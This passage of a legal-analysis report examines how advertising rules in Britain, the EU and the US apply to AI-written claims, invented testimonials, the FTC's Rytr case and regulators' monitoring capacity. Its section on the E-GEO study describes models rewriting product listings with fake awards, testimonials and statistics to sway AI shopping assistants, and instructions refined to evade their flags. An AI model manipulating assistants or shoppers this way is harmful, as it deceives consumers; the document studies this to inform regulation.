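The ASA cannot fine anyone or order refunds. It publishes its ruling and asks the advertiser for a written assurance that it will withdraw or amend the advertisement. If the advertiser doesn't give one, CAP's compliance team can take over. The team sets a deadline of about 24 hours if the ASA has already ruled, and usually allows five working days in other clear-cut cases. It can then ask whoever sold the advertising space to remove the advertisement. Amazon Ads, Google, Meta, TikTok and Yahoo currently volunteer to act on such requests. An advertiser that applies for an independent review of a ruling normally has to comply in the meantime.

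If that fails, the ASA can refer a misleading advertiser to Trading Standards, the local officials who enforce consumer law. Trading Standards decides for itself whether to investigate.

These sanctions can stop a campaign, but they do not take back what the advertiser earned from it. BetterYou's advertisement ran in a January issue and the ruling came in June, when few people were probably still reading the magazine. The company lost a slogan and some goodwill. A lamp maker whose software writes new copy every week would lose little if one advertisement were banned, although a ruling like BetterYou's would also stop it from making the same claim in other words.

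### Advertisements by machines and for machines

The ASA has no separate rules for AI-written copy. *AI and Deepfakes*, its advice from June 2026, explains that the CAP Code applies however an advertiser made the content, and that the advertiser remains responsible for any AI output it uses.

Rulings on automated advertising support that position. In a 2023 case, the ASA held the underwear brand Stripe & Stare primarily responsible for an image that Google's Performance Max system had picked from the brand's website. A 2025 case against Phlo Technologies is closer to copywriting, because a Google tool that automatically composes search advertisements wrote the headline "Weight Loss Injections". That amounted to advertising prescription-only medicines to the public, which British rules prohibit. The ASA again refused to accept automation as an excuse, as Dresden (2025) recounts in *After The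 ASA Upholds Complaints Against Nike, Lacoste And Superdry*.

Neither case involved an invented statistic. The Phlo headline broke the rules because of what it promoted, so evidence could not have made it compliant. The principle still extends to the lamp's 37% figure, because a model's output is not the documentary evidence that rule 3.7 requires.

The ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, published in August 2026, covers a different subject, advertisements for AI assistants, and applies the ordinary rules to them. A company that claims its app can work out the nutrients in a meal from a photo needs evidence that the app is accurate. Promises that an AI product will earn money resemble the earnings claims that the ASA has ruled against in advertisements for multi-level marketing. The ASA advises against implying that a chatbot can replace a qualified therapist. Vaguer promises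 about productivity may count as puffery.

The August guidance covers only how companies advertise these assistants, because the ASA cannot rule on how the products themselves behave. It does not settle what happens if an assistant on the lamp maker's website tells a shopper that the lamp has passed a clinical trial. That statement is the output of an AI product, but it is also a sales claim on the company's own site, where the CAP Code normally applies. There is a good argument that the maker would need proof under rule 3.7. Consumer law is clearer on this point.

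### Fines without a court

The consumer provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced regulations from 2008 and apply to anything traders have done since 6 April 2025. The prohibitions changed little. The CMA's guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), sets out the ones that matter most for advertising:

- Section 226 covers false or misleading information and deceptive presentation.
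- Section 227 covers the omission of material information.
- Section 229 covers traders who fall short of professional diligence, meaning the skill and care that honest practice in their field requires.

Conduct under these sections is normally unlawful only if it is likely to change a decision by the average consumer. The law defines such decisions broadly, and the CMA counts clicking through to a website as one. A false claim can therefore break the law by getting people to click, even if nobody buys the lamp. As in America, the company's own click data could help prove that effect.

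A single act can be a commercial practice, so one false answer from a shopping assistant to one customer is enough to count. The Act also covers manufacturers whose claims reach consumers through shops, and people who act on a trader's behalf, such as marketing professionals. If a trader could foresee that a group would be especially vulnerable to a claim, the claim is judged by its effect on an average member of that group. People with insomnia might well be such a group, since the guidance mentions poor health and a readiness to believe certain claims.

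The main change concerns enforcement. The CMA used to need a court order, but now it can decide cases itself. Section 195 of the Act, as Parliament passed it, deals with proof:

1. The CMA sends the trader a provisional notice alleging an unfair practice.
2. The trader responds.
3. While considering the response, the CMA may require evidence that any factual claim is accurate.
4. If the trader provides none, or the evidence is inadequate, the CMA may determine that the claim is inaccurate.

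The maximum fine is 10% of global turnover or £300,000, whichever is greater, according to Osborne Clarke's *CMA issues first fines under its new UK direct consumer enforcement powers* (2026). A lamp maker with a turnover of £1 million could be fined up to £300,000, or 30% of a year's sales. The CMA can also order the trader to compensate customers.

The CMA's early cases offer little guidance on what evidence it would consider adequate for a product claim, because none of them concerned such evidence. In April 2026 it fined two driving-school businesses belonging to the AA, a British motoring association, £4.2 million for "drip pricing", the practice of adding compulsory charges late in a purchase. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes this as the first direct enforcement action for a substantive breach. StubHub, a ticket marketplace, later paid £889,200 for the same practice, and Marks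 Electrical paid £720,000 for charging customers for pre-selected extras. The CMA fined Euro Car Parks £473,000 for not answering a request for information, after several of the company's officers mistook the CMA's letters for a scam.

Osborne Clarke lists "objectively false information" and businesses' use of AI among the CMA's priorities for 2026 to 2027. The lamp's untested 37% figure may not be "objectively false", but section 195 lets the CMA treat it as inaccurate if the maker cannot provide evidence for it.

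Some breaches are also criminal offences. A defendant can escape conviction by proving both that the breach was due to a mistake or another cause outside its control and that it took all reasonable precautions. A company that published generated copy without reading it would struggle to prove that.

### The European test for misleading claims

Britain's rules come from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which still governs advertising to consumers in the EU. Each member state has written the Directive into its own law and chosen who enforces it. In some countries a public authority does most of the enforcement, while in Germany competitors and consumer associations bring most cases in the civil courts.

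Article 6 prohibits misleading actions. A claim is misleading if it would probably change the average consumer's decision and is either false or likely to deceive that consumer despite being factually correct. The subjects the article lists include a product's benefits, the results a buyer can expect from using it ("65% of users sleep better") and the results of tests on it ("clinically proven").

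Article 7 prohibits misleading omissions, in which a trader leaves out information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision. A lamp maker that advertised one small, favourable trial and left out two larger, unfavourable ones would probably breach this article, much as POM's selective use of its studies broke American law. Authorities consider whether space was limited and whether the trader gave the information elsewhere. Those factors can excuse leaving minor details out of a short search ad, but they would hardly excuse leaving out the larger trials.

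Article 5 supplements these two articles with a general ban on practices that fall short of professional diligence and are likely to distort consumers' behaviour. Publishing generated figures that nobody has checked looks like a clear failure of diligence. Authorities rarely need to argue this, though, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *CHS Tour Services* (2013) that a claim which meets the conditions of Article 6 is unfair even if the trader took every care. In that case, an Austrian travel agency had told customers in its brochure that certain hotels were available only through it. Its contracts with the hotels supported this, but the hotels had broken them by letting a rival have rooms, without the agency's knowledge.

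A company that relied on a language model would have a weaker excuse than the agency, which at least had signed contracts. In a 2015 case, the court decided that a single mistake affecting a single consumer could be a misleading practice, whether or not it was deliberate. A Hungarian cable company had given one customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The same reasoning would apply to a single answer invented by a chatbot.

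### Proof on demand and proof in advance

Article 12 of the Directive requires member states to give courts or authorities the power to make a trader prove a factual claim, where this is appropriate given the circumstances and the trader's legitimate interests. If the trader provides no evidence, or too little, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate. Section 195 of the British Act gives the CMA much the same power.

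Neither provision specifies when the evidence must have been produced. Suppose the lamp's maker advertises "cuts time to fall asleep by 37%" with no evidence, then pays for a sound trial that happens to find 37%. The FTC and the ASA could both object that the maker had no evidence when the advertisement appeared. A European authority that demanded proof after the trial would receive it, and a true, well-supported claim is not misleading. The authority could still argue that the guess fell short of professional diligence, but it would have to show that a correct guess was likely to distort consumers' behaviour.

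In principle, this rewards a company for publishing a hundred generated claims and looking for evidence only for those that an authority questions. That is risky for health claims, because a proper sleep trial takes months and authorities set deadlines. It is less risky for claims that the company could test in an afternoon, such as the lamp's brightness, but those are also the easiest to test before publishing.

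Other European rules require more of traders before an advertisement runs. German courts generally expect scientific support for health claims to exist when the advertisement runs, and a claim about sleep could easily fall under that principle. Self-regulators have their own codes, as in Britain. Under the Irish code, set out in Ad Standards' *Misleading Advertising*, advertisers should satisfy themselves before publication that they will be able to provide documentary evidence. The rules are stricter for claims about the health effects of food, which the EU must authorise before anyone can use them.

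### Environmental claims since September 2026

Directive 2024/825 has brought environmental advertising closer to a duty of advance proof. It amends the 2005 Directive, and its rules have applied since 27 September 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *ASA challenges unsubstantiated green claims in travel ads* notes. Several kinds of claim are now on the list of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so an authority does not have to show that they would affect anyone's decision:

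- general praise such as "eco-friendly" or "green", unless the trader can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance, for example through the EU Ecolabel
- claims about a whole product that are true of only part of it
- claims that a product is climate neutral because the trader has paid to offset emissions
- sustainability labels that neither a public authority nor a proper certification scheme stands behind
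- false claims about how long a product lasts in normal use

Promises about future performance, such as "carbon neutral by 2035", now need a public, realistic plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must check progress regularly.

These rules matter for generated copy because models add filler such as "eco-friendly" to the description of an LED lamp without being asked. The term used to look almost like puffery, but now the maker must either back it with a recognised standard or say something specific in the same place, such as "uses 8 watts". The specific claim must still be true. An invented "lasts 50,000 hours" could also fall under the ban on false claims about durability.

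The ASA reached a similar result in Britain without new legislation. The clothing brand Superdry ran a Google advertisement for "Sustainable Style" and argued that 64% of items purchased contained sustainably sourced materials. Dresden reports that the ASA thought readers would take the words to mean that the clothes did no environmental harm at any stage of their life, and Superdry could not prove that.

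A companion proposal, the Green Claims Directive of 2023, would have gone further and required traders to have independent verifiers check explicit environmental claims before publication. The European Commission announced in June 2025 that it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the final negotiations stopped. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative website design, addictive features, influencer marketing and unfair personalisation. Its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of the year. The European Parliament and the member states would still have to agree to any proposal. The announced topics do not include a general duty to hold evidence before publication.

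### A label is no substitute for evidence

The transparency duties in the EU's AI Act are not a remedy for fabricated advertising claims. Under Article 50, providers of chatbots must ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images or sound must mark the output so that machines can detect it, with exceptions for tools that only assist with ordinary editing. Companies that use AI must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

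An ordinary lamp advertisement is unlikely to count as informing the public in that sense, so its text may need no visible label. Where Article 50 does require disclosure, it doesn't require evidence for the text's claims. The AI Act also leaves consumer law in force, so a company that marks its copy correctly still has to prove its 37% figure when an authority asks.

British law contains no general duty to disclose AI in advertising. According to the ASA's *Disclosure of AI in Advertising*, disclosure alone is very unlikely to fix a fundamentally misleading message. Its example is an AI-generated image that exaggerates what a cosmetic can do, with a note that AI made the picture. The note contradicts the impression without removing it. Adding "Written by AI" under the lamp's 37% would do even less, because it only identifies the author and doesn't change what the reader believes about sleep.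 Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people were about as easy to persuade when they knew they were talking to an AI, which gives little reason to expect readers to discount the number on their own.

### The lamp in three jurisdictions

With the evidence the maker has today, both figures would probably fail everywhere. The results diverge if good evidence turns up later.

| Claim and evidence | FTC | ASA | British Act and EU Directive |
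|---|---|---|---|
| "65% of users sleep better", with only the survey | Very likely a breach | Very likely a breach | Very likely a breach once an authority demands proof |
| "Cuts time to fall asleep by 37%", with no test | Breach | Breach | Very likely a breach once an authority demands proof |
| The same line, and a sound trial after publication finds 37% | Breach, though perhaps not worth a case | Breach of rule 3.7 | Probably not misleading |
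| "Clinically proven to cut time to fall asleep by 37%", and the same later trial | Breach | Breach | Misleading until the trial was complete |

The BetterYou ruling is a close precedent for the 65% claim. It also suggests that the maker could not make the line acceptable by rewriting it as "31 of 48 users said they slept better". BetterYou had also attributed its claim to users, but the ASA judged the claim by the benefit that readers would infer. Article 6 allows the same approach because it covers accurate statements that deceive. The British, European and American positions are very close on this point.

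"Clinically proven" removes the benefit of a later trial because the phrase describes evidence that already exists.

The financial consequences also differ. The FTC cannot directly obtain money for a first violation of the general ban on deception, and the ASA can never obtain any. The CMA could fine the maker up to £300,000, or more if its turnover exceeded £3 million, without proving that anyone there knew the figure had no source. In the EU, fines depend mostly on national law. When authorities in several countries act together against a widespread infringement, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in those countries.

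## Invented testimonials, reviews and endorsers

Even a perfect sleep trial would not make the whole lamp advertisement lawful, because it also quotes "Dana, nurse", an invented customer. Suppose her line reads, "After a night shift I want a warm, dim light, and this lamp gives me one." The line is deceptive even though the lamp does give a warm, dim light, because readers will believe that a nurse called Dana owns the lamp and likes it. They trust a customer partly because she has tried the product and gains nothing from a sale.

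### Two things to prove

An advertiser that uses a testimonial must be able to show that a real customer had the experience and described it. It also needs evidence for whatever the testimonial implies about the product, just as if it had made the claim itself. The bracelet seller in the ASA's 2015 case had customers' endorsements but no adequate evidence that the bracelet worked. The lamp's maker can demonstrate the warm light but can't show that Dana is a real customer.

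Software that compared Dana's testimonial only with the lamp's specifications would pass it. To catch an invented testimonial, the software would also have to look for a record of Dana. This is simpler than most checks on advertising because it only requires finding out whether the firm has her statement, and no expert has to judge whether a trial was good enough.

Errors are harder to notice when a model edits genuine praise. If a customer wrote "it helped a little, on some nights" and the model shortened this to "it helped", the testimonial would credit a real customer with a stronger claim than they made. The models in Takano's résumé experiment dropped qualifiers similarly.

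### Readers and software rarely spot a fake

Readers can't be expected to notice that Dana is invented. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were real or machine-written. Their accuracy averaged 50.8%, about the same as guessing. Leading language models given the same task did equally badly or worse.

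A third study compared how people and models judged whether reviews were real. People were suspicious of glowing reviews and especially prone to accept fake negative ones. The models tended to classify most reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, because a judge who called every review real would be right half the time on an even mix of real and fake reviews without identifying any fakes.

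Meng and colleagues cite earlier research in which software trained to detect machine-written reviews performed well on reviews that people struggled with, but also studies in which detectors failed when the model that had written the text was unknown. Even a perfect detector would not settle whether a review is genuine, because a real customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up an honest opinion, and a person paid to lie can do so without one. The researchers conclude that review sites need trustworthy checks that the reviewer bought the product.

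There is some evidence that AI-written reviews are already affecting ratings. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, analysed 13.8 million reviews posted in 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a business review site. They compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, with unverified ones in the days around OpenAI's price cuts and model launches. If cheaper or better AI leads to more fake reviews, the effect should appear mainly among the unverified ones.

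In the week after these events, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The change was modest, and new models accounted for most of it. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were using AI to attack their rivals. If so, those firms were producing the type of fake review that people in the other study found hardest to recognise.

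But the researchers could not see which reviews AI had written, or any that Trustpilot had already removed. Its filters may be better at catching self-praise than fake complaints. Genuinely unhappy customers might also have used the new models to write complaints they would otherwise not have bothered with.

### Invented awards for an AI reader

AI shopping assistants now read some product listings before shoppers do, and recommend a few. A seller can use a model to rewrite its page so that the assistants are more likely to recommend it. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether inventing evidence helps.

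The researchers matched each of 13,746 shopping requests, adapted from posts on an internet forum about durable goods, with ten Amazon listings. A language model acting as a shopping assistant ranked the ten listings. A second model, GPT-4.1, then rewrote one listing without seeing the request, and the assistant ranked all ten again. To test dishonest rewriting, the researchers used 200 of these pairs and 14 different instructions, including one to add fake awards and certifications. They told the assistants to put clearly misleading listings near the bottom and to name any that looked questionable.

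The table shows how often each assistant flagged the rewritten listing, and how many places the listing moved on average.

| Assistant | Fake awards and certifications | Invented testimonials and ratings | Invented precise statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.5%, down 3.7 | 99.0%, down 3.8 | 97.5%, down 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100%, down 2.1 | 100%, down 3.0 | 100%, down 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0%, down 1.9 | 100%, down 2.7 | 97.4%, down 2.2 |
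| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.4%, up 0.7 | 87.2%, up 0.5 | 62.9%, up 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5%, up 0.9 | 76.0%, up 1.6 | 59.5%, up 1.8 |

On average, an invented award moved a product's listing down with three assistants and up with two, DeepSeek and Llama. Those two flagged most of the fake awards, so they apparently often ignored the instruction to move such products down.

The high detection rates seem inconsistent with the models' failure to spot fake reviews, but the fakes they caught were probably crude. An assistant has no register of awards to consult, so it can only judge whether a listing sounds suspicious. It might flag a lamp that really won several prizes and pass one with a single modest award that the seller invented.

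In a further experiment, Bagga and colleagues had a model repeatedly revise some of the rewriting instructions to gain rank while avoiding flags. One instruction initially called for extreme superlatives, and every listing rewritten under it was flagged. After the revisions, fewer than 8% were flagged by any assistant. The final instructions asked for a neutral tone and no exaggeration, which the researchers take as a sign that honest improvement wins. That is encouraging, but they measured only rank and flags, not whether the final listings were true. They also didn't start from the instructions to invent awards, testimonials or statistics, so a discreet fake award might still work.

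### The rules on fake customers

Since neither readers nor software can reliably tell, the law puts most of the burden on the businesses that write, buy or publish testimonials.

In America, the FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how the general ban on deception applies to endorsements. An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience, and an advertiser can't use one to make a claim it couldn't lawfully make itself. Anyone presented as a user must have used the product. An advertiser may shorten a customer's words but not distort their meaning, so "it helped a little, on some nights" can't become "it helped". Since 2023 the Guides have also covered endorsers who appear to be people but aren't. Real endorsers must disclose their relationship to the brand, as the FTC's *Disclosures 101 for Social Media Influencers* (2019) explains.

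The Guides carry no penalties of their own, but the FTC's newer rule on fake reviews and testimonials, 16 CFR Part 465, does. The commissioners adopted it by a 5–0 vote in August 2024. It took effect that October and covers AI-generated reviews, according to *The Growing AI Conundrum*, an article by the American consumer group Truth in Advertising. The rule prohibits testimonials that materially misrepresent whether the person exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was.

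What a business has to know depends on what it did:

- A business that writes, creates or sells a fake testimonial breaks the rule, whose text sets no separate test of knowledge for this.
- A business that buys fake reviews of its products, or publishes a fake testimonial about them, breaks the rule if it knew or should have known that the testimonial was fake.

If the maker used its own software to write Dana's praise, the first provision seems to apply, because the maker created the testimonial. If an outside agency supplied it, the FTC would probably rely on the second. A maker that never asked the agency who Dana was could have trouble arguing that it had no way of knowing the testimonial was fake, particularly if it could easily have checked its own customer records.

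Because a specific rule bans invented testimonials, the FTC can seek civil penalties from the maker over Dana's, even for a first offence, if the maker knew or should have known of the ban. The 37% figure would normally lead only to an order to stop using it.

The European Union's list of practices that are always unfair has two entries on fake reviews. Point 23b bans traders from saying that reviews come from real buyers or users unless they have taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. Point 23c bans submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote products, commissioning others to do so, and misrepresenting genuine ones. "Dana, nurse" looks like a false endorsement under 23c. If the maker put her under the heading "Verified customers", 23b would probably apply too.

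The British equivalent is the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. It bans submitting or commissioning fake reviews, publishing reviews in a misleading way, and publishing them without taking reasonable steps to keep out fakes. It also bans offering traders services that facilitate fake reviews, which could apply to some software companies. The CMA can impose the same fines for these practices as for other unfair practices.

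The CAP Code addresses testimonials in advertisements more directly. Marketers must hold documentary evidence that a testimonial is genuine, unless it is obviously fictitious, and contact details for the person who gave it. Factual claims in the testimonial must not mislead either. A British lamp maker would therefore need Dana's contact details as well as evidence about the lamp.

### The Rytr case

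The FTC's main attempt to hold a toolmaker responsible for invented reviews was its case against Rytr, an AI writing service with 43 functions, from emails to song lyrics. Rytr introduced its "Testimonial & Review" function in April 2021. A subscriber chose a tone and typed a few keywords or a title, and the software wrote up to three reviews. Unlimited text cost $29 a month.

The FTC's *Complaint* against Rytr, published in September 2024, gives examples of reviews with details the user never entered. Rytr turned the inputs "this product" and "dog shampoo" into a review saying that the reviewer's dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. In a review of a replica handbag, it added a capacity of eight litres. Another user entered only a phrase about a nearby roofing company and a note about calling it for an inspection. The review began "I am a roofer by trade" and said the reviewer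 had been a client for over two years.

According to the FTC, 24 subscribers had each used the function to generate more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 39,200 for replica designer handbags and watches in December 2022 alone, and another generated more than 83,000 for packing and moving companies.

The FTC charged Rytr under the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine with giving its users the tools to deceive. It also charged that the service was unfair because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials. The commissioners voted three to two to bring the case and approved the final order on 16 December 2024.

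Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) objected that the FTC had not identified any published review written with Rytr. He thought the tool had an obvious honest use in helping people who find reviews hard to write. He argued that a company selling a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to deceive, because otherwise the FTC could also pursue the makers of pencils and printers. Holyoak noted that users could edit Rytr's drafts.

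Ferguson became chairman in 2025, and that July the White House told the FTC to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. On 22 December the FTC set aside the Rytr order with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the FTC's first action under the White House policy. Ferguson and Mark Meador, the only two sitting members of the five-seat commission, made the decision, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

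The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the facts alleged did not amount to a violation. It considers three situations in which the doctrine can apply:

| When a supplier can be liable | Why the FTC decided that Rytr was not |
|---|---|
| It gives sellers deceptive marketing material | The complaint did not allege that Rytr itself had created such material, or that anyone had used a false review |
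| Its product is inherently deceptive | The tool could write an editable first draft of an honest review |
| It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive | Large numbers of drafts did not show that Rytr knew of deceptive use, or even that anyone had published them |

The unfairness charge failed too, because the FTC saw no adequate allegation of likely harm to consumers or proper weighing of the tool's benefits.

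### Whether a toolmaker should answer for its users

No court ruled on either order, so they show only how two commissions with different members read the same statute. The commissions disagreed mainly about what an honest person could do with the tool and what Rytr should have concluded from its own records.

Truth in Advertising's *Comment to FTC re Rytr proposed order* (2024) stresses that users did not have to enter anything about their experience. That weakens Ferguson's comparison with a first draft, because someone who typed "dog shampoo" would have to replace almost every statement in the review to make it honest. The comparison with pencils is weaker still, because a pencil doesn't generate claims, such as that its owner is a roofer. Rytr could have asked users what happened when they tried the product, and written only from their answers. Consumer Reports (2024) argued that fake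 reviews persist because those responsible, including platforms that tolerate or facilitate them, face too few consequences.

On the other side, a draft deceives nobody until someone posts it, and that person knows whether they are a roofer. Some invented product facts are different, because the advertiser may not know they are false. A lamp maker might honestly believe that a model had found the 37% figure somewhere, but it can hardly believe that an invented customer is real. A ban on one dedicated function would also achieve little if users could get the same text from any general-purpose chatbot. The SIIA's *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), from a software industry association, repeats the objection that the complaint concerned speculative harms.

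The original case looks strongest in its argument about knowledge. Even if every request for replica goods returned three drafts, that subscriber made over 400 requests a day for a month, and nobody reviews their own purchases at that rate. The FTC was right in 2025 that this doesn't prove the reviews were published, but it seems a good reason for a company to ask questions. Ferguson's own test would allow a case against a toolmaker that saw such a pattern, learned where the reviews were going and carried on. The original complaint lacked evidence that Rytr had learned where the reviews were going. Investigators might have found that evidence by searching review sites for Rytr's text.

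For now, the FTC is concentrating on those who use AI writing tools. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) cites an FTC letter telling companies to comply with the 2024 rule. Setting aside the Rytr order did not weaken that rule, which the order does not discuss. A service like Rytr's might face more difficulty in Britain, because the ban there on facilitating fake reviews applies to the service itself.

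### People who never used the product

Dana is only a name and a job, but video and image generators can give her a face, a voice and a hospital backdrop. PYMNTS's *Brands Employing AI-Created Influencers on Social Media* (2026) reports a *Guardian* investigation into companies that promote products this way. The *New York Times* found hundreds of AI-generated doctors, healers and wellness influencers recommending supplements to Americans, according to MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026). In Denmark, *Falske læger på YouTube står bag 100.000 vildledende videoer* (Rasmussen, 2026) describes "Sofie Larsen", an invented doctor who advised older men about enlarged prostates in 21 YouTube videos. Some of the other invented doctors sold medicine.

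In August a vice-president of the National Advertising Division (NAD) told MediaPost that a virtual persona "by its very nature cannot have used a product". An avatar can still list a lamp's features, as a cartoon character might. But it can't truthfully say "I sleep better now", however good the evidence about the lamp, because nobody can prove that an avatar has used it.

Several recent laws instead address whether viewers know that a person in an advertisement is artificial. Since June 2026, New York has required anyone who produces an advertisement to disclose conspicuously any "synthetic performer" that they actually know it contains. The term covers a computer-generated figure that seems to be a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. The law concerns visual performances, so it would not apply to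 a text-only Dana. Law360's *Calif. AI Law Requires Ads To Disclose 'Synthetic Performers'* reports that California's governor has signed a similar bill, backed by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

Few advertisers seem to disclose their use of AI. Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, examined Facebook and Instagram advertisements from 509 brands and flagged AI-made media in about one file in 11. Only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*. The others did not necessarily break the law, since the software may have flagged some files wrongly and a law about performers doesn't require a label on an AI-made background. But 70% of the AI media imitated reality, so the near-total absence of labels is still striking.

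Even a labelled video of Dana could mislead, because some viewers may assume that the AI-generated actor is reading a real customer's words. The maker would need to use a real customer's words or make clear that the story is fiction.

*Ulovligt på flere niveauer* (Juul, 2026) reported in November that legitimate Danish firms were running Facebook advertisements with AI-generated people and made-up customer stories, a method that the fact-checking site TjekDet had previously associated with foreign scams. TjekDet showed three examples to the Danish consumer council, Forbrugerrådet Tænk, which judged all of them misleading, though no court has ruled on the advertisements.

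The companies replied that outside agencies had produced and published the advertisements. That defence is unlikely to help them much under European law. Point 23c covers traders who commission false endorsements. A company might argue that it ordered only an advertising campaign, not fake customers, but a misleading claim is unfair even if the trader took every care. The companies could also have discovered the problem by asking their agencies for the customers' names.

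## Whether enforcement can keep up with machine-written volume

The Danish consumer council could judge those three Facebook advertisements only because a fact-checking site had noticed them and kept copies. The legal duties to hold proof depend on a similar chain of events:

1. Someone outside the company sees the advertisement.
2. That person doubts one of its claims.
3. A regulator, court or competitor demands the evidence.
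4. Someone decides whether the evidence is good enough.
5. The advertiser stops making the claim.

This suits a campaign like BetterYou's, in which many people saw the same magazine page. It works less well for a company whose software writes thousands of advertisements, replaces them every week or talks to each shopper separately.

Volume mostly weakens the first two steps. If a platform shows each version of the lamp advertisement to a few hundred people, few of them will think of complaining. A rival lamp maker may never see the version aimed at people with insomnia. Readers also have little reason to doubt an invented percentage, since it looks just like a measured one.

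Short-lived variants can disappear long before the regulator rules on them. Taylor Wessing's *Advertising Quarterly* (2025) found that ASA rulings between mid-February and mid-May 2025 came an average of 170 days after the advertisement was published. If the lamp's maker replaces its copy every two weeks, a ruling that takes that long would arrive about five months after the advertisement disappeared. By then the software may have replaced the 37% claim with an invented figure about waking at night.

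Sales chats are even harder to police, because only one shopper sees each answer. Unless that shopper takes a screenshot, the company may hold the only copy, and it has little incentive to keep evidence against itself. An investigator can pose as a customer and ask whether the lamp has passed a clinical trial, but the assistant may answer other customers differently.

### Two advertisements out of 20,000

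Suppose the lamp's maker publishes 20,000 variants with four objective claims each, and its model fabricates 2% of the claims. Then 1,600 of the 80,000 claims are fabricated. If the fabrications fall at random, about 1,550 variants contain at least one.

A regulator that examines one advertisement in 10,000 will look at two of these variants, which contain eight claims. The chance that at least one of the eight is a fabrication is

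$$1-0.98^8 \approx 15\%$$

Even that is optimistic, because the regulator would have to ask for evidence on all eight claims to be sure of recognising a fabrication. The chance also falls if fabrications cluster. If the same 1,600 fabrications fill every slot in 400 variants, the chance of picking one of those variants is about 4%.

If fabrications are spread at random, a slightly larger sample of 38 randomly chosen variants, or about one in 500, has a 95% chance of including at least one fabrication. A regulator can therefore discover that a company has a problem without reading every advertisement. It needs copies of the advertisements, a way to choose among them at random and enough staff to examine the evidence for the 152 claims in the sample.

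Enforcement can keep up only if one decision covers the company's whole output. The ASA published 298 rulings in 2025, and a formal investigation cost it £1,227 on average, according to its *Performance against our 2025 objectives*. At those rates, investigating the 1,550 variants separately would take up about five years' worth of rulings and cost about £1.9 million.

### What automated monitoring finds

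The ASA also uses software, its *Active Ad Monitoring system*, to collect influencer posts and paid advertisements from social media, search engines and other websites. AI models pick out advertisements on a chosen topic and flag possible breaches, and ASA staff then decide whether to act. The table combines the ASA's 2025 figures with those in ASA and CAP's *2024 Annual Report*.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
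|---|---|---|
| Advertisements scanned | 28 million | 59.6 million |
| Advertisements amended or withdrawn | 33,903 | 22,383 |
| Of these, not for prescription-only medicines | About 2,500 | 399 |
| Published rulings | 280 | 298 |
| Rulings that began with the monitoring or data science team | 41 | 68 |

In 2024, proactive work with the monitoring system led to 94% of the amendments and withdrawals, and complaints led to the other 6%. The system's share of formal rulings is smaller, but it rose from 15% in 2024 to 23% in 2025.

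Scanning more than doubled in 2025, yet the number of advertisements amended or withdrawn fell by a third. Advertisers may have behaved better, or the ASA may have chosen different targets, and the figures don't show which. About 98% of the 2025 total concerned prescription-only medicines, which British companies may not advertise to the public. Software can recognise that breach from the advertisement alone, but it can't tell from the text whether there is evidence for the lamp's 37%.

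A trial on alcohol advertising had the same advantage. Language models assessed nearly 6,000 advertisements against all the alcohol rules, and experts reviewed those flagged, according to ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025*. About 96% appeared to comply. One common fault was advertising an alcohol-free drink without clearly stating its alcohol content, which reviewers can again detect without evidence from the advertiser.

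Monitoring can help with unproven claims once the ASA has ruled on them. After it ruled against airlines that called flying "sustainable" or "eco-friendly" without good evidence, a sweep of about 140,000 advertisements in April 2024 found only five that broke the rules. Software can easily search for phrases the ASA has already rejected. Invented statistics differ from one product to the next, so no list of forbidden phrases would catch them. But the ASA could search for "clinically proven" beside a percentage, choose results at random and ask those advertisers for their trials.

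Complaints remain the other main source of cases. In 2025 the ASA resolved 40,119 complaints covering 25,397 cases. The ASA's *2025 Complaints and Cases by Media* records that it investigated 2,794 informally and 383 formally, and did not investigate the other 22,220. Many of those probably raised no breach, but the small number of formal investigations shows how selective the ASA has to be, even before a large increase in volume.

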